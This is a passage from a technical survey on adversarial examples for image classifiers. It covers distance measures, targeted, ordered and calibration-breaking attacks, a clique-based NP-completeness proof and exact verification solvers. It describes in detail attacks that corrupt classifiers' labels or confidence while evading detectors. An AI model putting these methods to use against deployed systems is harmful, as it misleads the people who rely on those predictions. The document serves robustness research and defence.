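and the Jensen–Shannon distance is its square root.

| p_t | Jensen–Shannon distance | Total variation | −ln p_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.083 |
| 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.186 |
| 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.693 |

All three measures fall as p_t rises, so they rank any set of candidate images in the same order. Changing D only changes the δ_c needed. Bounds of 0.2 on Jensen–Shannon distance, 0.08 on total variation and 0.083 on Kullback–Leibler divergence accept practically the same images. When p_t is close to 1, the Jensen–Shannon distance is about √((1 − p_t)/2), so halving its bound cuts the probability allowed on wrong classes to a quarter.

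Alkhouri and colleagues print three targeted ImageNet examples that fit the formula. The target classes have probabilities of 0.98, 0.84 and 0.81. The formula gives distances of 0.10, 0.29 and 0.32, and the paper reports 0.12, 0.28 and 0.32.

The exception is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from prediction to target, which is infinite for every softmax output and so cannot rank candidates at all.

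The choice of D changes the length of the gradient with respect to the image but not its direction, because by the chain rule this gradient is the slope of D in p_t times the gradient of p_t. Suppose that p_t is 0.001 and the target's logit rises by a small amount s. Total variation then falls by 0.001s, the Jensen–Shannon distance by 0.0025s and −ln p_t by almost s. A solver that adds an image loss to the output loss would therefore need very different weights for the three measures at the start of a search. For one-hot targets, the cross-entropy that BOSS minimises and the Jensen–Shannon distance that it tests both depend only on p_t and fall as p_t rises, so they rank outputs identically.

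### Soft targets

For confidence reduction, the desired distribution puts 0.6 on the true class and spreads 0.4 evenly over the other nine, about 0.044 each. The table compares five outputs that all keep the true label. The last two columns give the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the desired distribution to the prediction, then from the prediction to the desired distribution.

| Output | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon distance | KL, target to prediction | KL, prediction to target |
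|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class: 0.6 true, 0.4 on one other | 0.36 | 0.54 | infinite | 0.88 |
| Even: 0.45 true, 0.061 on each other | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.045 | 0.046 |
| Even: 0.85 true, 0.017 on each other | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Five gaps: 0.6 true, 0.1 on four others, 0 on five | 0.22 | 0.38 | infinite | 0.32 |
| One gap: 0.644 true, 0.044 on eight others, 0 on one | 0.04 | 0.15 | infinite | 0.046 |

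With a bound of 0.2 on the Jensen–Shannon distance, the two-class output fails because the lost probability is spread unevenly, as it is with NewtonFool. The output with 0.45 on the true class passes, although its confidence is 15 points too low. An attacker who cares only about confidence in the true label should bound that confidence directly.

The choice of D can now change which of two outputs is closer to the target, which it could not do with a one-hot target. Under total variation, the five-gap output is closer to the target than the even output with 0.85 on the true class, but under Jensen–Shannon distance it is further away. Of these two outputs, a total variation bound of 0.23 accepts only the five-gap one, and a Jensen–Shannon bound of 0.3 accepts only the even one.

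The Kullback–Leibler divergence from target to prediction penalizes gaps most heavily. The one-gap output is well within a Jensen–Shannon bound of 0.2, yet its divergence in this direction is infinite. Softmax never produces an exact zero, but the divergence grows without limit as a predicted probability approaches zero. If each empty class in the two-class output had a probability of one in a million, the divergence would be 3.7.

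*KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) uses this kind of disagreement to detect attacks. Its detector compares an image's internal features with a typical example of each class, once by Kullback–Leibler divergence and once by counting the features that differ substantially. If the two measures give different nearest classes, the detector flags the image.

### Converting one bound into another

For soft targets, a bound on one distance gives only a range for another. Let h(u) = −u log₂ u − (1 − u) log₂(1 − u), the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability u. If two distributions have total variation TV, their Jensen–Shannon divergence satisfies

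1 − h((1 + TV)/2) ≤ JS ≤ TV.

The upper limit comes from *Lectures on Entropy. Part I*, converted to base 2. The lower limit is stricter than the quadratic one in those lectures and comes from *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008), which also shows that some pairs of distributions reach it. *DISCO* (2025) proves similar limits, quadratic below and linear above, for the divergence among any number of distributions.

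A total variation of at most 0.04 guarantees a Jensen–Shannon distance of at most 0.2. Conversely, a Jensen–Shannon distance of at most 0.2 only guarantees a total variation of at most 0.234. No such conversion exists from total variation to Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures* (2014) points out that the divergence can be arbitrarily large at a given total variation. A small Kullback–Leibler divergence in one direction also doesn't limit the divergence in the other.

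### When a bound on the output fixes the label

A tight enough bound on D determines the predicted label. Let a be the largest probability in the desired distribution and b the second largest. If the total variation between prediction and target is τ, no class's probability can differ from its desired value by more than τ. The top class then has at least a − τ, and every other class has at most b + τ. The label therefore stays with the top class whenever

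τ < (a − b)/2.

The limit is exact, because moving (a − b)/2 from the top class to the runner-up produces a tie.

In the confidence-reduction example, a is 0.6 and b is 0.044, so changing the label requires a total variation of at least 0.278. By the lower limit on JS, the Jensen–Shannon distance must then be at least 0.237, so a bound of 0.2 is enough to keep the label. Any image that met BOSS's output bound therefore had to keep the label to which the target gave 0.6, which explains why BOSS could reduce confidence without reducing accuracy.

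The 0.237 figure is conservative because the pairs of distributions that reach the lower limit don't include this target. Minimising the Jensen–Shannon distance directly over all outputs in which another class ties with the top class gives a threshold of 0.338. The table compares four targets for ten classes.

| Desired distribution | Total variation needed to change the label | Jensen–Shannon threshold from the inequality | Exact Jensen–Shannon threshold |
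|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 on one class, the rest even | 0.278 | 0.237 | 0.338 |
| 0.3 on one class, the rest even | 0.111 | 0.094 | 0.161 |
| 0.5 on each of two classes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If an attacker lowers the desired confidence from 0.6 to 0.3 and leaves the bound at 0.2, some outputs with a different label now pass, so passing no longer guarantees the desired label.

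A 50/50 target can't guarantee which label the classifier predicts at any positive bound, because a equals b. Outputs of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) are both within a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.01 from the target, but they have different labels. The bound can still rule out a third class, because a third class can tie with both only if the output is at a total variation distance of at least 1/3 and a Jensen–Shannon distance of at least 0.44 from the target. The three ImageNet boundary images that Alkhouri and colleagues print are consistent with this. Their distances from the target are 0.18, 0.25 and 0.41, and the two chosen classes always have the highest probabilities, though the split can be as uneven as 0.58 to 0.32.

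A bound on the input can also be used to guarantee a label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) considers a classifier that adds random Gaussian noise to each image, and takes p to be the resulting label distribution. The proof uses the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with a parameter α. For two images at ℓ2 distance L and noise with standard deviation σ, the divergence between the noisy images is αL²/(2σ²). Applying the same classifier to both cannot increase this divergence, so the two label distributions are at least as close. If the gap between the two most probable labels is large enough, both images must have the same top label.

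*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) notes that the Rényi divergence approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence as α approaches 1. With an ℓ2 bound of L = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label distributions is at most 0.125. Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), then limits their total variation distance to at most 0.25. If the probabilities of the benign example's two most likely labels differ by more than 0.5, no image within the ℓ2 bound can have a different label, so the search for an adversarial example has an empty feasible set.

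### Attacks that specify an order

Some attackers want to change more than the top label, because a program that reads a classifier's five best guesses may still find the right answer after an ordinary attack. Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks*, tested this on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. With a long search, the Carlini–Wagner attack always produced the target label, but the true label was still among the top five in 87% of cases.

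They therefore set a harder task, in which the k most probable labels must match a chosen ordered list that excludes the true label. Their method, adversarial distillation, turns the list into a target distribution over all classes. The first label gets a logit of 10 and each later one gets 0.3 less. Every other class gets a small logit that depends on how similar its name is in meaning to the names on the list. The softmax of these logits is the target distribution, and the attack minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from prediction to target plus a penalty on the perturbation. The divergence is finite because the target gives every class some probability.

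For a list of five labels, ignoring the similarity term, the target probabilities are about 0.33, 0.24, 0.18, 0.13 and 0.10, with 0.015 shared among the other 995 classes. The last two are so close that a total variation of 0.017 from these targets can make them tie, so only a very tight bound on D would guarantee the order. Such a bound would also reject many outputs with the right order, such as probabilities of 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, which have a total variation of 0.57 from the target. Zhang and Wu avoid this by using the divergence only to steer the search and judging success by the order.

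They compared their method, adversarial distillation, with a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack adapted to ordered lists, using 1,000 images and random lists of five labels. On the ResNet-50 network, with nine settings of the penalty weight and 30 steps for each, adversarial distillation succeeded in 81% of cases and the adapted attack in 29%. With 1,000 steps, both always succeeded, but the average ℓ2 distance was 1.35 for adversarial distillation and 2.16 for the adapted attack. With 30 steps, adversarial distillation succeeded 99.9% of the time when the list contained the five wrong labels the model already considered most likely, and 69% when it contained the five least likely.

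Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023), in *QuadAttacK*, object that a full target distribution asks for too much. It imposes specific probabilities on classes outside the list, and its loss takes no account of labels that are already in the right relative order. Their attack specifies only the order, as a set of inequalities between logits. With five classes and the list 2, 3, 1, the conditions are

z₂ > z₃, z₃ > z₁, z₁ > z₄ and z₁ > z₅.

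The conditions are hard to impose on the image directly because the network is not linear. Its last layer is, however, so each logit is a weighted sum of the features that enter that layer plus a constant. The attack repeats two steps:

1. Find the closest feature vector that satisfies the inequalities, with a margin of 0.2 between logits. This is a quadratic program, meaning a squared distance to minimise under linear conditions, and standard solvers can find the optimum.
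2. Adjust the image by gradient descent to bring its features closer to that vector while keeping the perturbation small.

The advantage over adversarial distillation grows with the length of the list. The table gives average success rates on ResNet-50 with random lists. The search used nine penalty weights with 30 steps each for lists of five labels, and one weight with 60 steps for longer lists.

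| Labels in the list | Adversarial distillation | QuadAttacK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 99.8% |
| 15 | fails | 94.0% |
| 20 | fails | 25.5% |

With 20 labels, the success rate was 92% on DenseNet-121 but 60% on the transformer ViT-B. Paniagua and colleagues also reset the optimiser after a few warm-up steps, which helped every method. This may partly explain why adversarial distillation did better in their five-label test than in Zhang and Wu's.

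Requiring only an order of labels, instead of a desired distribution, makes the feasible set much larger, which probably accounts for part of the improvement. But an order doesn't control confidence, since it can hold whether the top label has a probability of 0.9 or much less. An attacker who needs the model to be confident must add another condition.

### Attacks that change confidence and keep the label

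Conversely, other attacks control confidence without changing the label. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attack systems that act only on their most confident predictions. For example, a lender might approve only the applicants for whom its model predicts repayment with the highest confidence. Their method, ACE, lowers the model's confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones.

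ACE changes every pixel by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of the confidence gradient. If the label changes, it halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times. If every attempt changes the label, it returns the original image. The attacker needs to know the true label or have a good guess at it.

In one ImageNet test, Galil and El-Yaniv attacked a ResNet-50 without access to its gradients, using perturbations calculated on ten other networks. The largest allowed change was 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy stayed at 76.01%, but the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all possible confidence thresholds, rose from 7% to 44%. When they had full access to another network, EfficientNet, almost all of its 20% most confident predictions were wrong after an attack with the same limit. The attack works by changing the order of confidence across many images,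 so no single output needs to reach a particular value.

A related aim is to spoil calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Among predictions made with 80% confidence, a well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time. The expected calibration error is the difference between average confidence and accuracy within groups of predictions with similar confidence, averaged across groups and weighted by group size.

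*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) generalises ACE to four attacks. Each attack raises or lowers the cross-entropy from a one-hot distribution on either the true or the predicted label, without changing the predicted label. The table shows the effect on a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an input bound of 2/255.

| Attack | Calibration error |
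|---|---|
| None | 3.70% |
| Lower the true label's probability | 47.23% |
| Raise the true label's probability | 1.06% |
| Lower the predicted label's probability | 25.17% |
| Raise the predicted label's probability | 23.72% |

All four attacks use the same distance formula, so the large differences come from the choice of label and direction. Lowering the true label's probability does the most harm because it makes correct predictions less confident and can make wrong ones more confident. Raising it has the opposite effect and improved calibration here. Training the network on adversarial examples gave some protection, but the most damaging attack at this bound still raised the error from 9.03% to 13.54%.

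Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, designed four attacks that need only the model's output probabilities:

- Underconfidence: shrink the gap between the predicted label and the runner-up.
- Overconfidence: minimise 1 minus the predicted label's probability, which is the total variation from a one-hot distribution on that label.
- Maximum miscalibration: apply underconfidence to correct predictions and overconfidence to wrong ones.
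- Random confidence: draw a confidence level at random for each image and move towards it.

The underconfidence attack aims for a tie, which is where a bound on D cannot protect the label. The algorithm therefore checks the label after every trial change and discards any change that alters it. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy stayed at 88.1% while a ResNet-50's outputs changed as follows:

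| Attack | Average confidence | Calibration error | Average queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 | – |
| Underconfidence | 0.465 | 0.540 | 74 |
| Overconfidence | 0.996 | 0.124 | 16 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.502 | 0.606 | 73 |
| Random confidence | 0.514 | 0.558 | 69 |

Overconfidence does little harm because the model is usually right. With accuracy a and K classes, the highest possible calibration error is 1 − a/K, which is 0.991 here. Reaching it would require a confidence of 1 on every wrong prediction and 1/K on every correct one.

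Lowering confidence takes fewer queries than raising it by a similar amount. For images that started at about 90%, Obadinma and colleagues needed 8.5 queries on average to lower confidence to 78%, and 36.5 to raise it to 99%. Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), help explain the difference, since going from 0.90 to 0.78 lowers them by about 0.9, while going from 0.90 to 0.99 raises them by 2.4.

These attacks are also harder to detect than ordinary ones. The detector SpectralDefense was 98% accurate against the standard version of the same attack on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy fell to 65.5% against underconfidence attacks and to 50.5%, which is close to guessing, against overconfidence attacks.

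Emde and colleagues also calculate how bad calibration can get under any attack within a bound. They start from a classifier with added noise, for which existing methods guarantee the label and give each confidence a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The Brier score, one measure of calibration, averages the squared difference between each confidence and 1 if the prediction is correct, or 0 if it is wrong. The score is worst when every correct prediction has confidence l and every wrong one has confidence u. A correct prediction with limits of 0.7 and 0.9 adds at most 0.09 to the sum, and a wrong one with limits of 0.4 and 0.6 adds at most 0.36. The worst calibration error is harder to find, because changing a confidence can also move the prediction into another confidence group. They write this problem as a mixed-integer program, which combines continuous confidences with yes-or-no group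 assignments, and solve it approximately.

Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, propose a bound on calibration error for ordinary pretrained classifiers. The bound for each confidence group is the sum of the calibration error on unaltered images, an allowance for sampling error, and L·R, where R is the ℓ2 bound on the perturbation and L is the steepest confidence gradient in the group. The sampling allowance alone is 0.136 for a group of 100 images. They tested the method on 11 medical imaging tasks with R = 0.1. When the test images resembled those used to compute the bound, the measured error stayed within it for 90% to 99% of groups. When the two sets differed, that share was often much lower, falling to 23% for one network under some attacks.

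The bound is weaker than a proof because the gradient at the original image only approximates how fast confidence can change nearby, and the sampling allowance does not cover accuracy lost when a perturbation changes labels. The bound is also loose. On the two smaller transformers tested, it differed from the measured error by 0.32 to 0.50 on average, and the error cannot exceed 1.

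## The clique proof: why deciding whether an example exists is hard

The proof that the BOSS problem is NP-complete converts the clique problem, a well-known puzzle about graphs, into a small classifier with an input bound and an output target. Any method that always solved the BOSS problem would therefore also solve the clique problem.

### NP and the clique problem

A yes-or-no problem is in the class P if some algorithm always answers it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length. It is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. This translation is called a reduction. A problem is NP-complete if it is both in NP and NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem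 would give one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP, which most researchers doubt.

An adversarial example is itself the natural certificate for a "yes" answer, but a "no" answer has no comparable certificate, because showing that the feasible set is empty means ruling out every allowed input.

The proof uses the clique problem. A graph is a set of vertices, some pairs of which are joined by edges, and a clique is a group of vertices in which every pair is joined. Given a graph and a number k, the problem is to decide whether the graph contains a clique of k vertices. Checking a proposed group is easy, but a graph with 100 vertices has about 17 trillion groups of ten. The clique problem is NP-complete, so reducing it to the BOSS problem shows that the BOSS problem is NP-hard.

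### From a graph to a classifier

Alkhouri and colleagues start with a graph of n vertices and m edges. The classifier's input x has one entry per vertex, between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the vertex is chosen. The single hidden layer has one unit per vertex and one per edge, all of them ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

- vertex i: max(0, x_i − 1 + ε)
- edge between i and j: max(0, x_i + x_j − 2 + ε)

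Here ε is a small positive number. A vertex unit stays at 0 until x_i exceeds 1 − ε, and outputs ε when x_i is 1. An edge unit outputs ε when both of its vertices are chosen. The first logit, z₁, sums the vertex units, and the second, z₂, sums the edge units. Softmax turns the two logits into probabilities. The network therefore compares the number of chosen vertices with the number of edges among them.

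The benign example is all zeros, and the input distance is the mean squared error with a bound of k/n. The squared entries therefore sum to at most k, so at most k entries can equal 1. The desired distribution is the softmax of εk and εk(k − 1)/2, the logits that a k-clique produces. The output bound is zero, so the prediction must match the desired distribution exactly and the choice of D doesn't matter.

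With k = 4 and ε = 0.1, if the graph has a clique of four vertices, setting their entries to 1 and the rest to 0 meets the input bound exactly. The four vertex units give a first logit of 0.4 and the six edge units give a second logit of 0.6, so the probabilities are about (0.450, 0.550), the desired distribution. If one of the six edges is missing, the second logit is only 0.5 and the probabilities are (0.475, 0.525), so this input fails.

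The construction requires k > 3. A triangle has as many edges as vertices, so its target would be (0.5, 0.5), which the all-zero input also produces. Leaving out small cliques doesn't weaken the result, since a computer can check every group of three vertices in polynomial time.

### A gap in the proof and how to close it

A clique gives a feasible input. The harder half of the proof is showing that no feasible input exists without a clique. Alkhouri and colleagues argue that the first logit must equal εk to match the target, so at least k vertex units must be active, and that the second logit must then equal εk(k − 1)/2, which requires a clique.

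That does not follow, because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. Logits of 0.2 and 0.4 give the same probabilities as 0.4 and 0.6. The target fixes z₂ − z₁ at εk(k − 3)/2, or 0.2 in the example, but does not fix the value of either logit. The proof must therefore also rule out inputs that reach the right difference with fewer vertices or with partly active units.

The theorem survives, with a different argument:

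1. At most k vertex units can be active. An active unit needs x_i above 1 − ε, so k + 1 of them would make the sum of squares exceed (k + 1)(1 − ε)². The paper requires ε to be at most 1 − √(1 − 1/(k + 1)), which makes this at least k. In the example, five active units would need more than 5 × 0.81 = 4.05, and the limit is 4.
2. Let a_i be the output of vertex i's unit, which lies between 0 and ε. Each edge unit then outputs max(0, a_i + a_j − ε), so z₂ − z₁ is the sum of these terms over all edges, minus the sum of all the a_i.
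3. This difference is a convex function of the a_i. Over a box, a convex function reaches its maximum at a corner, where every a_i is either 0 or ε.
4. At a corner with t vertices on and e edges among them, the difference is ε(e − t). Since t vertices have at most t(t − 1)/2 edges, it is at most εt(t − 3)/2. For t from 0 to 4, this limit is 0, −ε, −ε, 0 and 2ε.

When k is above 3, the difference reaches the target only if t = k and every possible edge is present, which makes a k-clique. If the graph has no k-clique, the difference always falls short of the target by at least ε.

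The repair depends on the entries being at most 1. The proof assumes this, but the paper's definition of the problem allows any real numbers, and then the reduction fails. For example, a star with a central vertex joined to 13 others, which are not joined to each other, has no clique of four. Setting the central entry to 2 and the others to 0 gives a sum of squares of 4, which is allowed. The central vertex unit outputs 1.1 and each of the 13 edge units outputs 0.1, so the difference is 1.3 − 1.1 = 0.2, exactly the target. This problem doesn't arise for images because pixel values have a maximum. For unrestricted inputs, an extra layer that replaces x_i with 1 − max(0, 1 − x_i) would cap each entry at 1.

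The proof also depends on the input distance. The counting step works for squared error, and also for ℓ1, since five active units in the example would add up to more than 4.5. It doesn't work for ℓ∞, because a bound of 1 lets every entry be 1, and any smaller bound excludes the input that marks the clique. The reduction also doesn't cover 1 − SSIM, the distance that BOSS uses on images. The theorem is about a problem in which d is part of the question, so one choice of d that makes the problem hard is enough.

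### Whether the problem is in NP

For the problem to be NP-complete, a computer must also be able to check a proposed x in polynomial time. Alkhouri and colleagues say this is easy to verify, but real numbers and exponentials both complicate the check.

A certificate has to be short, but a real number can have infinitely many digits. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, describe the same difficulty in the art gallery problem, which asks how few guards can see every point of a polygon. The guards' coordinates can be arbitrary real numbers, and no one has found a way to replace them with short ones. The problem is complete for ∃ℝ, a class that contains NP and is probably larger. So when the solution to a problem is a list of real numbers, we have to prove that the problem is in NP.

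*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) recounts such an argument for ReLU networks with linear conditions on the input and the logits. The certificate is a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off, rather than the input itself. Once the list is fixed, the network is linear, so finding an input that fits the list and the conditions is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

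Certificate size is simpler to bound for digital images. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) assumes that every input fits in a fixed number of bits and that different inputs are at least some minimum distance apart. A digit image with 784 pixels of 8 bits each is a certificate of 6,272 bits. The clique reduction still works under this restriction because its solutions contain only zeros and ones.

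The softmax also introduces exponentials such as exp(0.2), which have no finite decimal expansion, so the desired distribution in the reduction can't be written down exactly. Rounding it and allowing a small output bound solves this. In the example, the target can be (0.45, 0.55) with a total variation bound of 0.01. A clique's output is within 0.0002 of this target, and without a clique every allowed output is at least 0.025 away. For larger cliques, setting ε to 1/k² keeps the gap in probability above 0.23/k², so the number of digits needed grows slowly. The problem is therefore hard even when the output only has to be close to the target.

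A computer checking a certificate can approximate D to any number of digits, but if D is very close to δ_c, it may not be clear how many digits are enough. One solution is to define p(x) as the output of a fixed-precision program, which is also what BOSS's exit test uses. Another is to leave a margin. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) does this for networks with smooth activation functions. It requires the answer "yes" if some output comes within δ of the target region and "no" if every output is more than 2δ away, and it excludes cases in between in advance. Under either convention, the BOSS problem is in NP if the inputs have finite precision and a computer can evaluate the distances in polynomial time.

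### Hardness for other networks and distances

Before BOSS, researchers had studied the closely related problem of deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on both the input and the resulting output. According to Alsmann and colleagues, Katz and colleagues, who developed the verifier Reluplex, claimed in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange proved it in 2021.

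Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, works through the reduction, which starts from 3SAT. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. The network has one input r_i for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "X₁ or X₂ or X₃" becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃),

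which is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1. A negated variable enters as 1 − r. The network adds up the clauses, and the output condition requires the sum to equal their number.

Fractional inputs would break this reduction, because setting every input to 0.5 satisfies every clause of every formula. The network therefore also computes max(0, r − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − r) − 0.5 for each input r. This value is zero only if r is 0 or 1, and the output condition requires it to be zero for every input. The clique reduction needs no such check, because convexity rules out any gain from fractional values.

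Marro and Lombardi prove that finding an adversarial example for a ReLU classifier is NP-complete under ℓ∞, a case the clique reduction does not cover. They extend the result to the other ℓp distances and to targeted attacks. Proving a classifier robust around an input is therefore coNP-complete, as hard as proving that a 3SAT formula has no solution.

They also show that making a network robust is harder still. An attacker needs to know whether there is an allowed input that changes the label, while a defender needs to know whether there are network parameters that keep the label the same for all allowed inputs. This combination of "there is" and "for all" puts the defender's problem in a class called Σ₂ᵖ, for which it is complete even if the network has to be robust at only one input. If Σ₂ᵖ is larger than NP, as most theorists believe, the defender's problem stays hard even for someone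 who can solve any NP problem instantly. The result depends on which parameters the problem allows, since a network with all its weights set to zero gives every input the same label and is therefore robust.

A defence that acts after training can reverse this advantage. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack runs an exact attack on each incoming input and flags the input if another label is reachable within ε. If an attacker changes the label by moving x to a point x′ within ε, then x is a differently labelled input within ε of x′, so Counter-Attack flags x′. To fool it, the attacker must move further than ε and find a point with no other label nearby, which is a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem. However, Counter-Attack must solve an NP-hard problem for every input, and it also flags unaltered inputs that lie near a decision boundary.

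The problem is easy if the network's only activation function is the identity, because the search is then a single linear program, as Bollig notes. Limiting the number of layers does not make it easy, because the clique network has only one hidden layer, although that layer needs n + m units.

Bournez and colleagues prove that the problem is also NP-complete for ReLU networks with at most four neurons in each layer and no limit on depth. They list width 3 as NP-complete too, width 1 as solvable in polynomial time, and width 2 as open. If a width-4 network can run on its own output any number of times, no algorithm can decide in general whether its output ever reaches a given region.

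These narrow networks store a long string of bits in a single input. Each 0 becomes the digit 1 in base 4 and each 1 becomes the digit 3, so 011 becomes 0.133 in base 4, about 0.484. The proof therefore needs very precise inputs. Four 8-bit inputs have only 4.3 billion combinations, which a computer could try one by one. For images, the clique and 3SAT reductions are more relevant, since they need many inputs but only two values for each.

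The problem remains hard at lower precision when the network has many inputs. Alsmann and colleagues show that the version with linear conditions is still NP-complete when the network runs in fixed-point or floating-point arithmetic. The 3SAT network uses only the constants 0, ½ and 1, and its sums never exceed the number of clauses, so it runs correctly with few bits.

An earlier result had suggested that the problem is harder for such quantised networks, at least as hard as any in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Alsmann and colleagues attribute this to conditions that can refer to individual bits. Their own results show that such conditions aren't enough on their own, because the problem remains NP-complete if the network's numbers are already stored at the working precision. The problem becomes PSPACE-hard when it also specifies the bit-width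 separately. A bit-width of 1,000,000 takes only a few characters to write, but each input value then takes a million bits, too many for a short certificate.

The activation function matters more. Bollig shows that if networks may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic version of ReLU, deciding arbitrary logical statements about them is equivalent to Tarski's problem about real arithmetic with exponentials. Nobody knows whether any algorithm solves that problem. A BOSS problem with softmax can be written as a statement of this kind, although a simple one, so we can't assume it is in NP with exact real arithmetic. Bournez and colleagues prove NP-completeness with the margin between δ and 2δ for sigmoid, tanh and other common smooth functions at width 6. Their theorem does not cover softmax or attention.

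### Exact solvers

An exact solver has to account for whether each ReLU is on or off. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues wrote robustness as a feasibility problem in which each ReLU is an "or" of two cases: either its input is negative and its output is 0, or its input is at least 0 and its output equals its input. To make the problem manageable, they kept only the case that holds for each ReLU at the benign example. This leaves one region on which the network is linear, and a linear program finds the nearest adversarial example in that region, though a closer one may exist outside it.

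Checking every region separately could take 2^h linear programs for h ReLUs. Branch and bound usually needs far fewer because it can rule out many regions together. Suppose a ReLU's input y lies between l and u, where l < 0 < u. Its output is then at most u(y − l)/(u − l) and at least λy for any λ between 0 and 1. Replacing each undecided ReLU with these linear bounds gives a bound on the network's output. If that bound falls short of the target, the whole group of regions is infeasible. Otherwise the solver picks an undecided ReLU, splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases, and calculates tighter bounds for each case.

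The clique network with four vertices gives a small example. Let the vertices be A, B, C and D, with every edge present except the one between C and D. As before, ε is 0.1 and z₂ − z₁ must reach 0.2. With the best choice of λ for each unit, the limits are:

| Vertex units fixed so far | Upper limit on z₂ − z₁ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.450 |
| A off | 0.180 |
| A on, B off | 0.164 |
| A and B on, C off | 0.164 |
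| A, B and C on | 0.182 |

The first limit is too loose to decide anything. The other four rows cover every possible input, and their limits are all below 0.2, so no input reaches the target. The network's nine ReLUs allow up to 512 on-off patterns, but three splits were enough. For the complete graph, the limit with all four units on is exactly 0.2, and the input with every entry equal to 1 reaches it.

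*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes how current solvers speed this up. The solver α,β-CROWN, which won the annual verification competition VNN-COMP from 2021 to 2024, adjusts the slopes λ by gradient ascent and processes thousands of branches at once on a graphics card. If it stops before settling every branch, it returns "unknown", so it never reports a property as proved when it isn't.

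Memory then becomes a limit, because the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons take about 4 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the weights between two graphics cards and assembled each layer only when the solver needed it. This reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks and left the calculated bounds identical to the last bit. With this method they completed a proof for a large residual network on CIFAR-100. In 2017, Reluplex left most of its ℓ∞ searches unfinished on a far smaller digit network. The CIFAR-100 proof is a single case, so it doesn't show how often a solver would finish on similar networks.

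### What the hardness result leaves open about trained networks

NP-completeness describes the worst case. The reductions use networks with weights set by hand to encode difficult graphs or formulas, and training may never produce similar networks. The proofs also don't show how often a heuristic such as BOSS's generator misses a feasible image. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that their results hold only in the worst case, but they expect the gap between attack and defence to matter in practice because networks can learn very complex functions.

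Their experiment suggests that finding near-optimal attacks is often easy on small trained networks. They used about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and networks with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. For each image, they took the closest adversarial example under ℓ∞ from a pool of six standard attacks and random noise, and compared its distance with the exact minimum from the solver MIPVerify. The pool's distances were on average 4.1% too large on MNIST and 2.2% too large on CIFAR-10. A faster version of the pool did about as well and took roughly eight hours on one desktop computer. The main experiment, including the exact solutions, took about 45,000 processor-core hours.

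The comparison leaves out the cases where MIPVerify couldn't confirm an optimum (12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10), which may well include the hardest ones. The networks were also small and inaccurate, with at most 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the result may not carry over to larger models.

Current solvers can't take a BOSS problem directly. The standard file format, VNN-LIB, describes a problem by linear constraints on the inputs and outputs. Bounds on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distance can be written this way, but a bound on 1 − SSIM can't. Solvers can work with logits as outputs, but they would need linear conditions in place of the bound on D.

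For a one-hot target, two linear conditions on the logits approximate the limit on output distance. Suppose that a ten-class classifier must give the target class a probability of at least 0.92, which corresponds to a Jensen–Shannon distance of about 0.2. The probability is always high enough if the target's logit exceeds every other logit by at least 4.64, and always too low if its lead over at least one other class is below 2.44. A solver can therefore prove that the feasible set is nonempty by finding an allowed input with a lead of at least 4.64 over every other class, or prove that the set is empty by showing that no allowed input has a lead of at least 2.44. If the largest achievable lead falls between these values, the solver needs a closer approximation of softmax to decide.

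## One solver, several input distances: what changes in the images found

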